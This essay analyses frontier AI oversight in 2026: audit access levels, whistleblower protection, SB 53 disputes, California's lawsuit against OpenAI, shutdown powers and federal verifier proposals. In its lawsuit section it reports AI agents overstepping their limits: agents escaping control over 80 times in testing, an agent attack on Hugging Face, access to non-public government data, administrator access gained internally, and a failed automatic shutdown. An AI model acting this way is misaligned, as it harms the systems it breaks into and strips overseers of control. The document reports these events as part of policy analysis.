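- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly reaches conclusions about a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives the auditor more non-public information, so it depends less on the company's statements and can look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
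- **Level 3** takes even less on trust and requires access and methods that are not yet practical.
- **Level 4** would let the auditor rule out the possibility that the company had deceived it about anything important. This is not yet feasible either.

For example, an auditor might be checking whether a filter blocks questions about biological weapons. At level 1, the auditor might test a copy of the system that the company supplied and accept the company's word that customers get the same filter. At level 2, the auditor might also examine records and interview staff to check this, though a company determined to hide something could still deceive the auditor.

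METR's access at Anthropic seems to be moving towards level 2, while OpenAI's narrower projects look closer to level 1. Even an audit that finds no problems can't currently rule out serious deception by the company.

Audit findings also go out of date quickly, because a company may change a model or its safeguards within days. The proposal therefore calls for findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. It also acknowledges that a badly designed scheme could reduce audits to ticking boxes. Some of its many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and may gain from a larger role for auditors. But the proposal also recommends a body that would supervise auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

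The weakness of the tests themselves is harder to fix. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure test results mean much outside the test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems get more complex, especially when several agents work together. An auditor can find out fairly reliably whether a company ran a test it had promised, but even a completely independent auditor would find it much harder to determine whether the model is safe.

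### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a problem that evaluators never thought to look for. SB 53 gives some employees legal protection if they report it. But an employee usually sees only part of a problem, and a report helps only if its recipient can judge the evidence and act on it.

The law also may not protect people who speak to an outside evaluator. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on handling sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. CNBC reports that Balesni said some of his former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

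The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Still, the case points to a difficulty with embedded evaluators, who rely on candid conversations with staff, since an employee may reasonably wonder whether answering Apollo's questions honestly could count as mishandling confidential information. thezvi reports that all three researchers considered OpenAI's November agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge.

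In November, a California state report recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That would help more people go to the authorities, but employees who talk to a private evaluator would need explicit protection too.

### Allegations under California's law

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 penalises large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, so a breach of OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework could also break the law. OpenAI had rated the model High for cyber ability. The watchdog argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

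OpenAI rejected this reading but called its own wording "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The company said it needed the safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber ability with the ability to work alone for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability. It had explained this in the safety report it released with the model.

The watchdog's reading fits the text of the framework better, because the condition about long-range autonomy appeared in a later explanation. But OpenAI could plausibly argue in court that the explanation reflected what it had always meant. Either way, a company gains from writing an unclear rule if it can clarify the rule when it releases a model the rule may cover.

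The second set of allegations, in September, concerned OpenAI's compliance framework. The framework, published in May, divides severe risks into cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and requires a risk level from one to three for each. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no such levels for the preview or full release of GPT-5.6, or for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and had assessed these models under its Preparedness Framework, which remained the basis of its approach. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), relaying Fortune, reports that the watchdog answered that the Preparedness Framework contains no separate assessment for loss of control.

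This allegation is easier to check, since anyone can look for the levels in the system cards. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned levels without publishing them. Showing a violation might therefore require internal records and a ruling on what the company must publish under the framework.

Neither allegation is a finding that OpenAI broke the law. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties in SB 53, and The Midas Project has no right to see OpenAI's records. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims that companies tend not to keep safety commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The two OpenAI disputes are consistent with that, but a group that looks for broken promises will naturally say less about the ones companies keep.

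### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. His office calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

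California's complaint against OpenAI makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other treats unsafe development and testing as a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. As reported, neither claim seeks the penalties in SB 53, the state's AI statute, so the state's most important frontier AI case so far relies mainly on much older laws.

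A nuisance claim gives the state some advantages over SB 53, which defines reportable incidents narrowly and ties many duties to what the company wrote in its framework. The claim lets a court consider the danger to the public directly. But a judge would have to decide how much care a developer owes when it tests a dangerous model, without a detailed legal standard to apply.

The case also shows that a state can learn much more than a watchdog can. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October. According to the complaint, the company told the office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These are incidents OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that models reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

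OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Similar incidents elsewhere could make it harder to show that OpenAI's practices were unusually bad, but they don't show that it was careful enough. When the suit was filed, no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

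The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be only $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for instance by the number of misleading statements. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits the court finds it made through misconduct, and these requests are probably more important.

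Bonta argues that the company's safety promises were deceptive. If he wins on this point, companies will have a stronger reason to keep their promises, but they may also make fewer, as they might under SB 53.

### Other investigations and lawsuits

Attorneys general from other states have joined a coalition demanding answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. OpenAI also made safety commitments to attorneys general when it restructured in 2025. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that those commitments covered the kinds of decisions behind the Hugging Face incident, including how to supervise an unreleased model and when to resume training. If so, the attorneys general may be able to demand an explanation from OpenAI's non-profit parent without proving a breach of SB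 53.

Public Citizen and other non-profits have sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them suspend further AI development, according to a secondhand report from the Russian trade site Sostav, which cites MediaPost. No company framework currently guarantees such a suspension. A court order this broad looks much harder to win than one to fix particular practices.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition regulator, has opened an industry-wide inquiry. An official confirmed it on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it could ask whether a company's safety claims were true. But it has no frontier AI standard to apply if a company discloses that its safeguards are weak.

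The European Commission can take a case through all four steps under the AI Act. But it has had these powers only since August 2026, and the public may not hear about a request for documents until much later.

Investors who bought Anthropic's shares can also sue if the registration statement misstated or left out something material, and they generally don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. The usual American protection for honest forecasts doesn't cover a company's first public share offering, which matters because Anthropic based its November threshold finding on a forecast. But these cases compensate investors for losses on their shares, and a company that described a danger accurately would have a good defence even if it did nothing to reduce it.

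### California's new audit laws

California has begun to build the auditing system it would need for stronger rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. He then ordered state agencies to move faster, requiring them to publish the criteria for the independent organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

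These laws should make it easier to find a qualified auditor, but a register doesn't make a frontier developer hire one. Newsom therefore asked for advice on requiring outside evaluators and independent checks of the frameworks. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the measures he asked about, including a way to shut a model down in an emergency, were in the stricter bill he vetoed in 2024.

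### The November 2026 recommendations

Under the resulting state report, California rather than companies would decide much of what counts as safe. The state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that large developers would have to meet both during training and after release.

Licensed verifiers would turn the state's standards into tests. They would assess companies continuously and give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning verifiers to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. This would directly address the problem Saurous described, although a verifier would still need cooperation from staff.

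Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and more kinds of incident would count. The wider definition may matter more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the deadline still ran from discovery, cutting it to 48 hours would not have shortened the week before OpenAI made that discovery.

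State officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. A developer could challenge the order in court, but would have to obey it in the meantime unless the court suspended it. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models. This requirement is sensible, given that OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September. A shutdown order would be much less useful for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

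California would also gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to design AI. According to CalMatters, companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Officials could then act on findings like the one Anthropic announced in November. But they would need to define the activity they were limiting, and Anthropic has struggled to define its own threshold for it.

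The recommendations have no legal force. The legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with legislators on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Anthropic's head of global affairs, Tino Cuéllar, said the company was encouraged by the report's progress on independent evaluation. In the remarks CalMatters quotes, he does not commit Anthropic to supporting the shutdown power or a limit on self-improvement.

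### Proposals for a federal standard

In June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules based on "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. These include SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This would give companies one national set of rules but could still leave them to write most of their own standards. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act the same week as OpenAI's blueprint.

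*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a stricter plan in which a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every covered framework. The standards would apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on AI training in the past year. California uses revenue instead of training costs, so it could miss a heavily funded company that hasn't sold much yet.

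ARI's plan distinguishes compliance, which is whether a company follows its framework, from adequacy, which is whether the framework is good enough. The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI concern only compliance, so there would have been nothing to allege if OpenAI had written a weaker framework and followed it. Under ARI's plan, private verifiers could eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy.

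In the first phase, government examiners would conduct all the examinations, because ARI thinks no healthy market for private verifiers exists yet. In the second phase, each company would choose an accredited verifier for each type of risk, and the government would examine the company as well. In the third, the company would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, while still conducting some examinations itself. If two examinations produced very different results, the regulator would investigate why.

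Companies would pay their verifiers through a fund run by the regulator. No verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one company, and verifiers would rotate. Passing an examination would not protect a developer from lawsuits. ARI would give private verifiers some protection while the government was examining the same risks, but would reduce it once the public depended mainly on the verifiers' work.

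The plan would also require quarterly confidential reports on how far companies had automated their AI research, including the share of computing power used for autonomous work and how much of the output people had checked. Companies would have to report major changes within four business days. Public companies already report their finances to the Securities and Exchange Commission in a similar way. Under this rule, the government would not have had to rely on wording changes in a share filing to learn that Anthropic's research was accelerating.

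ARI would let federal officials halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. California's proposal seems to leave it to the developer to challenge an order in court, so the state could more easily keep a model offline, including by mistake.

### Cost, capacity and frozen standards

Both plans would cost money. California might make audits more expensive by adding a surcharge to auditors' fees to help fund CalCompute, a public computing service. But an audit bill of $2 million would be no more than 2% of the training budget of any company covered by ARI's plan. Delay would probably be a bigger problem for companies, since even a few weeks can matter when rivals release models every few months. The Trump administration wants faster AI development, partly because of competition with China, and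 is unlikely to support rules that slow American companies.

California has financial reasons to hesitate. The Los Angeles Times reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. A regulator able to shut down either company's models would put some of the state's income at risk.

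A stronger objection is that governments may lack the capacity to do this work. They would need to hire people who could otherwise work for the companies to judge models that the companies' own experts find difficult to assess. ARI proposes special pay and hiring powers for this reason. It expects that the government could keep its expertise but might not be able to examine every company and risk continuously. If private verifiers filled the gap before good tests existed, companies might receive official approval that meant very little.

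Standards can also become outdated, which is one reason Ziosi and her co-authors favour flexible rules. Regular revision would help, and ARI's scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But ARI would let the regulator relax a technical requirement only if the public's margin of safety did not shrink. The regulator would find that very hard to show with today's tests, so it might keep an obsolete rule.
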